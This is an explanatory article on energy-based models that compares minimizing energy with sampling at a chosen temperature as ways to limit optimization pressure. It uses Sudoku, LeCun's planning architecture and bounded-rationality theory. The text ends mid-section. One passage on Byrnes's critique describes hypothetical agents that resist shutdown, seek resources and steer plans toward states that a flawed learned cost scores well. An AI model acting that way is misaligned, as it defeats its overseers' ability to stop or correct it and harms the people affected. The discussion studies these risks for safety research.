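# Sampling low-energy outputs versus minimizing energy: temperature and inference steps as controls on optimization pressure

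## Energy, temperature and two ways to get an answer

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the energy, to every candidate output. The lower the energy, the better the candidate fits the input or the goal. The vocabulary comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into low-energy states and heat drives them out again. Researchers have built such models since the 1980s for tasks including handwriting recognition, image restoration and protein design.

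An energy function ranks candidates but doesn't determine which one the system should return. One procedure returns the lowest-energy candidate that a search can find. Another draws a candidate at random, favoring low energy to a degree that depends on a setting called the temperature. Both can use the same energy function. The choice between them matters for mild optimization, the AI safety problem of designing systems that pursue a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme. Temperature and the number of inference steps (the computation steps a system takes to produce an answer) both look like ready-made controls for this purpose.

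### A Sudoku grid as an energy function

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and no digit may repeat within a row, a column or a three-by-three box. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, which makes 810 pairs of cells that must differ. Let the energy of a filled grid be the number of those pairs that hold the same digit. A correct solution then has energy 0, a grid full of fives has energy 810, and a grid of random digits averages 90, because any two cells match one time in nine. Prates and Lamb (2018), in *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos*, write this energy as

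E(σ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ δ(σᵢ, σⱼ)

where σᵢ is the digit in cell i, j runs over the 20 neighbours of i, and δ is 1 when the two digits are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum visits every pair twice, so it gives twice the count above, with the same ranking of grids.

A model can also learn its energy from examples. Training lowers the energy of known solutions and raises the energy of competing answers. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, trained an energy on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, without supplying the rules. In every training run, the model learned a positive energy penalty for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and no other penalties.

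Sudoku is unusual because its rules completely define a correct solution. When a model learns an energy from human judgements or a limited set of examples, the system optimizes a proxy that may differ from what the designers want.

### Minimization and gradient descent

Minimization means returning the output with the lowest energy. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) defines inference as holding the observed input X fixed and choosing the answer Y that makes E(Y, X) smallest. In Sudoku, X is the set of clues and Y is the digits in the blank cells. If there are only a few possible answers, a program can score them all. Prates and Lamb found that random puzzles are hardest for exact solvers at about 27 clues. A puzzle with 27 clues has 54 blank cells and 9⁵⁴ possible fillings, or roughly 3 × 10⁵¹, which is too many to score, so the program has to search.

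For outputs that vary continuously, the standard search is gradient descent. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which energy rises fastest, and each step moves the candidate a little the other way:

x ← x − a ∇E(x)

Here a is the step size. A Sudoku digit can't change by a small amount, so solvers run the descent on continuous values instead. Hoover and colleagues represent each cell by nine probabilities, one per digit. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) run the descent on a neural network's internal state and then decode that state into a grid. Their system reaches 99.9% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles.

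Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may be at a shallow local minimum far above the global one. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that when an energy function has many local minima, the starting point can determine the final answer. In practice, minimization therefore returns the lowest energy that a given search found from its starting point.

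### The Boltzmann distribution

The random procedure needs a rule that turns energies into probabilities. The usual one is the Boltzmann distribution, also called the Gibbs distribution:

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

T is the temperature. Many works use its inverse, β = 1/T. The term p₀ is the reference distribution, meaning the distribution over outputs before any selection by energy. Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of p₀(x) exp(−E(x)/T) over all outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the 27-clue puzzle that sum has 3 × 10⁵¹ terms, so nobody can compute it by listing them. Most sampling methods get by without it, because Z cancels when a program compares two candidates:

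p(x)/p(y) = [p₀(x)/p₀(y)] × exp(−(E(x) − E(y))/T)

Textbooks often leave out p₀, which treats all outputs as equally likely beforehand, but in many applications p₀ carries a great deal of information. In Dai and Du's description of language model fine-tuning, p₀ is the pretrained model, the energy is the negative of a reward, and the temperature is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. At very high temperature, the energy stops mattering and the system samples from p₀. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the lowest-energy outputs that p₀ allows. Outputs with zero probability under p₀ keep zero probability at every temperature.

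Suppose three outcomes have energies 0, 1 and 3, and each has a reference probability of one third. At T = 1 the weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−3) = 0.050. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.418, gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The exponents are multiplied by 0.5 at T = 2 and by 5 at T = 0.2.

| Temperature | Energy 0 | Energy 1 | Energy 3 | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
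| No selection | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| T = 2 | 0.547 | 0.332 | 0.122 | 0.70 |
| T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.36 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 |

At T = 0.2, sampling is already close to minimization, but how close depends on the scale of the energies. Only the ratio E/T enters the formula, so multiplying every energy by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. LeCun and colleagues point out that energies have arbitrary units, so separately trained models may not share a scale. Rescaling doesn't affect minimization, because the lowest-energy output stays the same.

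### Langevin dynamics

For continuous outputs, a small change to gradient descent produces samples from the Boltzmann distribution. With a flat reference distribution, the Langevin update is

x ← x − a ∇E(x) + √(2aT) ξ

where ξ is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution at every step. The gradient pulls the candidate downhill and the noise knocks it about. Setting T = 0 removes the noise term and leaves exactly the gradient descent update. A reference distribution that is not flat adds one more term, a T ∇log p₀(x), which pulls the candidate towards outputs that were likely to begin with. That term also disappears at T = 0, so plain gradient descent ignores p₀ except perhaps in where it starts.

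The update samples correctly only in the limit of small steps and a long run. For the energy E(x) = x²/2, the Boltzmann distribution is a bell curve with variance T, but a step size of 0.1 gives a long-run variance of T/0.95, about 5% too large. The effect of the starting point also fades gradually, with 35% of the initial displacement remaining on average after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. A run that stops early samples from something between its starting distribution and the Boltzmann distribution, so the number of steps is a second possible control, separate from temperature.

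Discrete outputs, such as Sudoku solutions, need a different sampler. In *Techniques for Solving Sudoku Puzzles*, Chi and Lange (2012) tested simulated annealing, which proposes random swaps of two cells. It always accepts a swap that reduces the number of rule violations, and accepts one that adds violations with probability exp(−increase/T). A swap that adds one violation is therefore accepted 37% of the time at T = 1, 0.7% of the time at T = 0.2, and never at T = 0. Chi and Lange started at a temperature of 200 and lowered it by 1% every 50 steps. The method solved 97% of their hard puzzles but only 3% of a set of 95 very hard ones, while backtracking, a systematic search through partial solutions, solved them all.

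A positive temperature during a search is not evidence that the final output is a Boltzmann sample. Simulated annealing uses noise to escape shallow minima, then cools to settle into a deep one. Hoover and colleagues search Sudoku grids at a positive temperature but stop at the first grid whose energy falls below a threshold, which selects for low energy whatever the temperature was. Chen and colleagues add noise to their descent to encourage exploration, with the noise level as a separate setting, and when they draw several answers they keep the one with the lowest energy.

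Others do use temperature to shape the output itself. Protein designers sample trained models at an artificially low temperature to get sequences that work. Fields, Ngampruetikorn and colleagues (2025) analyse this practice in *Understanding temperature tuning in energy-based models*. Lowering the temperature makes outputs more believable but less varied.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far a selection rule moves outputs away from the reference distribution and towards low energy. There are several ways to measure it.

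The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio between the new distribution and the old one:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

It is zero when selection changes nothing. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits and natural logarithms in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Its meaning depends on the second distribution. Fields and colleagues use the true data distribution as the second one, so the same formula measures how wrong the samples are.

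The maximum probability ratio is the largest value of p(x)/p₀(x) over all outcomes. If it is 10, an outcome with a one in a million chance under p₀ has at most a one in 100,000 chance under p. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the outcome with the lowest energy has the largest ratio.

An older measure, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), scores the outcome a process achieved. The score is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of an outcome at least that good without optimization. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. That post extends the measure to actions by averaging the score over the outcomes an action might produce. The last column below shows this average for the three-outcome example.

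| Temperature | KL divergence (bits) | Maximum probability ratio | Yudkowsky's measure, average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| T = 2 | 0.21 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| T = 1 | 0.56 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| T = 0.2 | 1.53 | 2.98 | 1.58 |
| Minimization | 1.58 | 3 | 1.58 |

Yudkowsky's average starts at 0.72 bits because even a blind draw sometimes gives a good outcome. At the other end, both measures give 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. They also agree for a solver that always returns the single solution of a 27-clue Sudoku, which scores about 171 bits on either measure when compared with filling the blanks at random.

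Between those extremes, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the energy-0 outcome has a reference probability of only 1%, and the other two have 49.5% each. At T = 1 the KL divergence is 0.50 bits, slightly less than when the reference probabilities are equal, but the maximum ratio more than doubles, to 4.6. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while one rare outcome becomes much more likely. If that outcome is harmful and its low energy is misleading, the ratio is more informative.

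Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so raising the worst energy in the example from 3 to 300 would not change any outcome's score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores measures that also use the size of the differences, but they have problems. One depends heavily on how bad the worst conceivable outcome is, even if it never happens. Another grows when the utility scale is multiplied by a constant, so it depends on the choice of units, as temperature does.

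The measures also depend on the reference distribution. The Sudoku solution that scores 171 bits against random digits would score 1 bit against a human solver who gets the puzzle right half the time. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that choosing the default distribution is essentially the whole problem. The choice matters in practice for mild optimization, because staying close to p₀ is only reassuring if p₀ is itself safe. The measures also don't count computation, so a thousand inference steps that barely move the distribution score lower than one step that moves it a long way.

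### Three positions

The first position is to minimize energy by returning the lowest-energy output the search can find, and to put the effort into getting the energy function right. The second is to sample from the Boltzmann distribution and use the temperature to set how strongly sampling favours low-energy outputs. The third is to cap how much selection can raise any outcome's probability. A quantilizer does this by drawing at random from the best fraction q of the reference distribution, which makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution.

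In Sudoku, zero energy means a correct grid, so there is little to dispute. But the maze solver of Hoover and colleagues learned an energy that is lower for a maze with no path marked than for the correct path, on every maze they used for development, so an exact minimizer would return the wrong answer. Their program solved all 1,000 test mazes because it started with every open cell marked, removed dead ends one at a time at T = 0, and stopped as soon as no single change would lower the energy. A more thorough search of the same energy would have done worse. The three positions differ on what to do when the energy is an imperfect proxy like this, and on how often lowering it further leads to overoptimization, the point past which a better score on the proxy means a worse result.

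## The case for minimizing energy

People who favour minimization treat inference as a search for the best answer. If the energy ranks answers correctly, a random draw can't beat the top-ranked one. They would fix a wrong ranking by improving the energy. They also build safety requirements into the energy, by adding terms that raise it for dangerous outcomes. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning and founded AMI Labs.

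### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans by minimizing energy. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts the state that would follow each action. A cost module gives every predicted state an energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. To decide what to do, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, runs the world model forward to predict the states s[1] to s[T], and adds up their energies:

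F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The agent then changes the actions to lower F, using gradient descent or, for discrete actions, methods such as tree search. Once it settles on a plan, it carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the agent also learns the world model and part of the cost.

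LeCun's lecture slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025) illustrate planning by minimizing energy with a trip from New York University to Paris. At the top level, the energy is the distance to Paris. Reaching the airport becomes a subgoal with its own energy, the distance to the airport, and the lower-level plan for reducing that distance is to go down to the street and take a taxi. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun applies the same method to chemistry. Given a model that predicts how a compound behaves, optimization finds the changes that would give the compound a desired property.

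The 2025 slides treat safety as a second kind of energy term. The task objective measures distance from the goal, while guardrail objectives are fixed terms that apply to every state along the predicted path. A taxi ride that reached the airport but injured a pedestrian would therefore have a high total energy. *World Models*, LeCun's (2026) slides from an April lecture at Brown University, keeps this arrangement. Search finds actions that accomplish the task subject to the guardrails.

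The 2022 paper lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: program each response, define an objective, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer the objective that an expert seems to follow. LeCun argues that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours. It also works better when conditions change, because the agent can look for a new way to satisfy it. A guardrail term has a similar advantage over a list of banned actions, because it can rule out a dangerous plan that no designer foresaw, provided the world model predicts the danger and the guardrail term penalises it.

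Two details of the 2022 design weaken this protection. LeCun requires the built-in cost terms to be immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but another module sets the weight of each term in the total for each task. A guardrail with a weight near zero would have almost no effect. The agent also has a fast mode, in which a trained policy reacts to the current state without using the world model or the cost. LeCun proposes training that policy to imitate the results of planning, so it may learn to follow the guardrails, but nothing checks its actions against them before it acts.

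### Why LeCun treats probabilities as optional

In his slides, LeCun presents probabilistic models as a special case of energy-based ones and gives the Boltzmann formula for converting energies into probabilities. The 2022 paper calls that conversion "not at all a necessity" and treats the energy as the fundamental object. By April 2026, LeCun was advising other researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones.

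One reason to minimize energy is that it doesn't require the normalizing constant Z. For video or robot sensor readings, Z is an integral over a space with a huge number of dimensions, and LeCun considers probabilistic modelling intractable there. Dropping Z also leaves designers freer to choose the scoring function and the training method. This is an argument against models that must compute a probability for each output, but a weaker one against sampling, because Langevin dynamics doesn't need Z either.

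Another complaint is that errors accumulate in language models, which draw each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a predicted distribution. LeCun argues that if every token has an independent probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 500, that is 0.7%. The argument depends on the assumption of independence, which fails for a model that corrects its wrong steps. In his 2026 slides, LeCun himself credits current AI with writing code and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which take long chains of tokens.

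The agent still has to deal with an unpredictable world. LeCun's world model includes a latent variable z for whatever the agent can't observe, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. To judge how well a future y fits a past x, the model uses the value of z that gives the lowest energy:

F(x, y) = min E(x, y, z), taken over z

This quantity is called the zero-temperature free energy. At a temperature T above zero, the free energy is −T log Σ exp(−E(x, y, z)/T), summing over z, and it depends on how many values of z fit and how well the best one fits. Suppose one future has a single explanation with energy 1, and another has 100 explanations with energy 4 each. The first future fits better at zero temperature, with a free energy of 1 against 4, but the second fits better at T = 1, where its free energy is 4 − ln 100, or about −0.6, and the first's is still 1.

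The 2025 slides suggest drawing z at random or sweeping through its possible values, then planning for the average or worst case. Drawing z at random makes the forecast random, but the planner still chooses the action by minimization.

### Guardrails and the number of forbidden outcomes

Sampling at a temperature can also violate a guardrail often if forbidden outcomes far outnumber allowed ones. Suppose a guardrail adds 10 to the energy of every forbidden outcome, all outcomes are otherwise equally good, and forbidden outcomes outnumber allowed ones by a million to one. At T = 1, each forbidden outcome is exp(−10), or 0.000045, times as likely as an allowed one. Together, the forbidden outcomes are about 45 times as likely as the allowed ones, so the sampler violates the guardrail about 98% of the time. At T = 0.5, the factor is exp(−20) and the violation rate falls to about 0.2%, while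 exact minimization never violates the guardrail.

Ratios this large arise easily. If a plan has six steps, and each step has ten options of which one is safe, then 999,999 versions of the plan are forbidden and one is allowed. With twelve steps, the ratio is about a trillion to one.

| Temperature | Violation rate, a million to one | Violation rate, a trillion to one |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
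| T = 1 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| T = 0.25 | under 0.0001% | 0.0004% |
| Exact minimization | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.5, the sampler is almost always safe on the short plan and almost never safe on the long one. It produces a safe plan more often than not only if the penalty divided by T exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of bad outcomes to safe ones, which is 13.8 for a ratio of a million and 27.6 for a trillion. To choose a high enough penalty or a low enough temperature, a designer needs a rough count of the bad outcomes, whereas minimization doesn't depend on that count.

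How often a sampler violates the guardrail also depends on how the penalties add up. The example adds a single penalty of 10 to an unsafe plan, however many unsafe steps it contains, whereas LeCun's guardrail costs apply to each state along the path. If every unsafe step added 10, a sampler at T = 1 would violate the guardrail on only 0.5% of twelve-step plans, because most of the trillion bad plans would have penalties of 100 or more. The problem remains for harms that appear only once, in the final outcome.

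The example also assumes that forbidden outcomes offer no advantage on the task. Suppose one of the million scores 11 better. Its total energy is then −1, against 0 for the allowed outcome, so exact minimization always returns it. A sampler at T = 1 returns it only about 6% of the time, although it still picks some forbidden outcome 98% of the time. With a finite penalty, minimization fails if even one forbidden outcome has a task advantage larger than the penalty, while sampling can fail simply because there are many forbidden outcomes.

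Supporters of sampling can reply that a hard constraint removes the problem. Dai and Du write a constraint as an energy that is 0 inside the permitted set and a large number C outside it. Designers can instead give forbidden outcomes zero probability in the reference distribution, which in effect makes C infinite and rules them out at every temperature. A program can get the same result by drawing at T = 1 and redrawing whenever the outcome is forbidden, which takes about 46 draws on average in the million-to-one example. An infinite penalty also keeps the minimizer from choosing forbidden outcomes, since no advantage on the task can outweigh it.

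Hard constraints need a reliable test for which outcomes are forbidden. A Sudoku program has such a test, but an agent told not to hurt people would probably have only a learned score for predicted states, and a hard limit on that score would sometimes allow harmful outcomes and rule out harmless ones. The million-to-one example is therefore a strong argument against combining sampling with a modest penalty, but a weak argument against sampling where a reliable test exists.

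Exact minimization is also an idealization, because a real search can stop at a local minimum inside the forbidden region. The case for minimizing therefore depends partly on how close practical search comes to the true minimum.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

On puzzles, it can come very close. The Energy-Based Reasoners of Chen and colleagues start each puzzle with a vector of random numbers for each cell and improve these vectors by gradient descent on a learned energy. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, computes the energy from the puzzle and the current vectors. The Sudoku version has 1.8 million parameters. A separate layer translates the vectors into digits. The same energy guides the steps, signals when to stop and ranks the answers from repeated runs. Energy-Based Transformers, a related design, run the descent on the candidate answer itself.

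Chen and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each rearranged in 1,000 ways that keep it valid, and tested it on 422,786 others. One run solved 99.4% of them, and taking the lowest-energy answer from five runs raised this to 99.9%. Accuracy rose with the number of iterations, each made up of 21 descent steps.

| Iterations | Descent steps | One run | Lowest energy of five runs |
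|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168 | 92.04% | 99.15% |
| 16 | 336 | 96.83% | 99.69% |
| 32 | 672 | 98.74% | 99.84% |
| 64 | 1,344 | 99.41% | 99.90% |

Training used at most four iterations, but more iterations kept helping well beyond that number, though by less each time. Most puzzles don't need 64 iterations. Stopping each run as soon as the gradient became small kept the same accuracy with an average of 5.6 iterations, because easy puzzles finished early and hard ones continued. The energy also ranked answers well, since picking the lowest-energy run was nearly as accurate as picking the best run by checking against the solution.

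To measure what the energy contributed, Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with an update the network learned directly and left the rest of the training the same. Single-run accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The starting figure is below 99.4% because this comparison used a simpler form of training. The fall shows how heavily this system relies on energy descent, but it overstates the advantage of energy descent over learned updates in general. The Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a learned update with training designed for it, solves 87.4% of the same puzzles with three to four times as many parameters.

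A minimizer can give different answers on different runs. Chen and colleagues tested this on N-Queens puzzles, where the task is to complete a partly filled chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Many boards have several solutions. With 20 runs per board, their system found 98.1% of the distinct solutions on 8×8 boards and 92.0% on 10×10 boards, counting at most 20 solutions per board. The best earlier system in the comparison, GRAM, found 89.7% and 57.5%. Almost every run of their system also gave a valid answer.

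This variety depended on the training method. A simpler version, trained on one descent at a time toward one target solution, found 75.9% of the 8×8 solutions, and only 65.4% of its single runs were valid. The full method ran two descents in parallel and trained on the better one, using the valid solution closest to it as the target. Good coverage doesn't make the outputs Boltzmann samples, because nothing ensures that the system returns each solution with the right frequency.

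The system also adds noise at every descent step, at test time as well as in training, so it isn't a pure minimizer. The numbers in the state have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on N-Queens and 0.4 on mazes. On Sudoku it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05 during the run, a schedule that resembles simulated annealing. With those Sudoku values and the step size of 250, the Langevin formula gives a temperature that falls from 0.00032 to 0.000005, a factor of 64. These temperatures are only nominal, because the formula assumes small steps and the system rescales its state after each one.

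Mazes were harder, with one run matching the labelled route on 87.4% of 30×30 mazes and the lowest-energy answer from five runs matching on 88.3%. Counting any shortest path as correct raises the single-run figure to 94.1%. In one version of the maze energy, cells on the path contributed negative energy, so a long detour could have lower energy than a short route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by requiring every cell's contribution to be zero or more. They changed the energy and kept the search, as supporters of minimization recommend.

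### Training on the states the optimizer visits

A learned energy is least reliable far from its training examples. LeCun's 2022 position paper describes this problem for contrastive training, which raises the energy only where training places a wrong example. It warns that the number of wrong examples needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Where there are no wrong examples, the energy may be low by accident, and a search for low energy will tend to find those places.

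Chen and colleagues deal with this by training on the descent itself. In each round, they run descent on the current energy for up to 21 steps, decode the last seven states into answers and compare those answers with a known solution. They adjust the network so that the same descent would end nearer to the solution, and the next round continues from where the run stopped. If the descent falls into a false minimum, the state there decodes to a wrong answer, and the adjustment reshapes the energy around that minimum. A further training term rewards runs that settle on correct answers and penalises runs that settle on wrong ones. Removing that term without replacing it reduced accuracy on Sudoku to 45.3%.

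Any remaining false minima should therefore lie mostly in regions this optimizer doesn't reach. The Sudoku results are consistent with this. Running the descent for 16 times as many iterations as in training made the answers more accurate, whereas exploiting errors in the energy would have made them less accurate. Some false minima remain, and a run can settle on a wrong answer, which is partly why Chen and colleagues compare energies across runs.

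The protection is specific to the optimizer used in training, since a different or more thorough search could reach states that training never corrected. The method also requires known solutions, because training corrects outputs by comparing them with those solutions.

### Byrnes's objection

Nobody has a set of correct answers for checking a guardrail meant to prevent harm to people. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that LeCun's proposal leaves out the essential part, how to obtain an energy worth minimizing. LeCun's 2022 paper mentions possible built-in terms for pain, hunger, curiosity, human company, praise, and distress at human pain, but doesn't explain how to compute them.

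Some of these terms would work against human control. An agent whose energy is high when its battery is low has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it from recharging. Byrnes thinks leaving out such terms wouldn't be enough, because almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

Byrnes sketches how engineers might build one of the social terms. People would score video frames for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the agent. A network would learn to predict the scores, and the engineers would freeze it and install it in the cost module. That network might give an excellent score to a scene of people on a permanent morphine drip, thanking the agent for it. It would also misjudge scenes unlike its training examples, and a planner that searches for low energy would tend to choose plans leading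 to scenes the network wrongly scores well. These errors would remain because the cost module is immutable. The part of the agent that estimates long-term costs is also prone to errors that the planner can exploit when it evaluates a plan unlike any tried before.

Byrnes accepts that a suitable cost function probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. Writing that function down is still an open problem. When a commenter asked whether this gap is the whole alignment problem, Byrnes agreed and added that the 2022 paper makes no progress on it.

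The published reply *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture, including a component called the Altruism Controller. It accepts that the result would not be provably safe and notes that other practical approaches, such as training language models on human feedback, aren't either. That is correct, but an error in the score can do more damage under pure minimization. Fine-tuning on human feedback usually limits the effect of a mistaken reward by penalizing movement away from the pretrained model, whereas pure minimization has no such limit.

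LeCun expects engineering to deal with failures of this kind. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. Chen and colleagues, for example, repaired the maze energy after they saw that detours had low energy and traced the cause. They could recognise a detour because every maze came with a known shortest path. In Byrnes's examples, the guardrail itself gives a harmful plan low energy, so engineers would need an independent measure of harm to notice the mistake.

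## The case for sampling at a chosen temperature

Supporters of sampling expect some errors in the energy function to remain after every correction, so they would limit how strongly the system favours low energy. Their mathematical argument is that, for any given KL divergence from the reference distribution, no other distribution has a lower average energy than the Boltzmann distribution.

### The lowest average energy for a KL budget

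Suppose designers want low energy but also want outputs to stay close to the reference distribution p₀. They can put a price on moving away. For any distribution q over outputs, define the total cost

F(q) = Σ q(x) E(x) + T × KL(q‖p₀)

The first term is the average energy. In the second, T is the price of one nat of KL divergence, in units of energy. To find the q with the lowest cost, start from the Boltzmann distribution, p_T(x) = p₀(x) exp(−E(x)/T)/Z, and solve for the energy:

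E(x) = T log p₀(x) − T log p_T(x) − T log Z

Putting this into F(q) cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

F(q) = T × KL(q‖p_T) − T log Z

The last term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the expression is smallest when q is the Boltzmann distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

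The result about budgets follows in one step. If some other distribution had a lower average energy than p_T and no more KL divergence, its total cost would be lower too, which the proof rules out. The three-outcome example from earlier, with energies 0, 1 and 3 and equal reference probabilities, shows the trade at T = 1:

| Rule | Average energy | KL divergence (nats) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
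| No selection | 1.333 | 0 | 1.333 |
| Even choice between the best two | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.905 |
| Boltzmann distribution | 0.365 | 0.385 | 0.750 |
| Minimization | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

Choosing evenly between the two best outcomes gives a higher average energy and a higher KL divergence than sampling from the Boltzmann distribution. Minimization gives the lowest energy, but compared with Boltzmann sampling, T times the KL divergence it adds is greater than the energy it saves.

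The trade-off has a simple form when energies under the reference distribution follow a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the density, proportional to exp(−E²/2), by exp(−E/T) and completing the square gives a curve proportional to exp(−(E + 1/T)²/2), which is the same bell curve shifted down by 1/T. The average energy is therefore −1/T, and the KL divergence between the two curves is 1/(2T²). Because the reweighting depends only on energy, the KL divergence between the distributions over outputs is also 1/(2T²).

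| Temperature | Average energy | KL divergence (nats) | Share of reference outputs with energy this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | −4 | 8 | 0.003% |

Halving the temperature doubles the improvement in energy and quadruples the KL divergence, so the improvement grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Experimenters had seen roughly this pattern when training language models on human feedback, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, listed it as something their own theory did not yet explain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that a square-root curve is an upper limit as long as the reward does not have heavy tails. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical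 Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the limit with an exact formula that holds for any distribution of energies:

fall in average energy = T × [KL(p_T‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖p_T)]

In the normal case both divergences equal 1/(2T²), and the formula gives 1/T again.

Real systems often fall short of this limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated it for a model that summarizes Reddit posts and for one that must respond safely to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout, but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the high end. Three standard training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below it. So a model trained with a KL penalty may not be close to the Boltzmann distribution that the penalty defines.

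The theorem also concerns only the energy the system uses, which may be a flawed proxy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which, at the same KL divergence, an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward than stopping training early, but no more true reward.

### Sampling as a result of limited computation

The same formula appears in a theory of how agents decide when thinking uses up resources. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a choice depends only on the probability of the narrower set and rises as that probability falls, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithmic cost meets these conditions, so narrowing a choice to one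 option in eight must cost three times as much as narrowing it to one in two.

Under these assumptions, moving from an initial habit p₀ to a final choice distribution p carries a penalty of T times the KL divergence between them. An agent that minimizes the sum of this penalty and the expected energy of its choices follows the Boltzmann distribution. When T is zero, thinking carries no penalty and the agent always picks the best option, but as T becomes very large, the agent falls back on habit.

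Finding the best trade-off between energy and effort is harder than minimizing energy, so an agent with limited resources could not do it. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent needn't solve this problem. It draws options at random, remembers the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. An observer who sees many such choices can describe them with a probability distribution. In one example, the agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, and it does best by stopping after about 35 draws.

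They then argue that the inverse temperature, 1/T, plays the role of the number of draws, N. Their theorem shows that the Boltzmann and best-of-N distributions become nearly identical as 1/T and N grow. This is weak support, because both distributions concentrate on the best option in that limit and would converge anyway. At moderate temperatures, the two can differ.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent of this kind acts optimally by taking one random sample from its choice distribution. Always picking the most probable option instead would exceed the information limit. In the three-outcome example at T = 1, it would use 1.099 nats, while sampling uses 0.385.

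They also give an exact way to draw the sample. The agent draws an option from p₀ and accepts it with probability exp(−(E − E_min)/T), where E_min is the lowest possible energy. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Their simulation has a million options, whose utilities (negative energies) are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At T = 0.1, this method takes about 19 draws on average and reaches an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a blind draw. At T = 0.01, it takes about 199 draws and reaches 0.99. Exhaustive search would reach 1, but it would take a million evaluations.

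The number of draws depends on how rare the good options are, not on how many options there are. If the reference distribution fills the blank cells of a 27-clue Sudoku with random digits, sampling at a temperature low enough to return the solution reliably would take about 10⁵¹ draws.

The theory has a larger gap as an argument for mild optimization. It sets T by how scarce computation is, so T should fall as computation becomes more plentiful, and an agent with abundant computing power would end up close to pure minimization. Any reason for that agent to keep the temperature up has to come from distrust of the energy function.

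### KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating

Bayesian statistics offers one case for sampling at a chosen temperature. Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty minimizes the objective F(q), with the negative reward as the energy. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than keep training stable.

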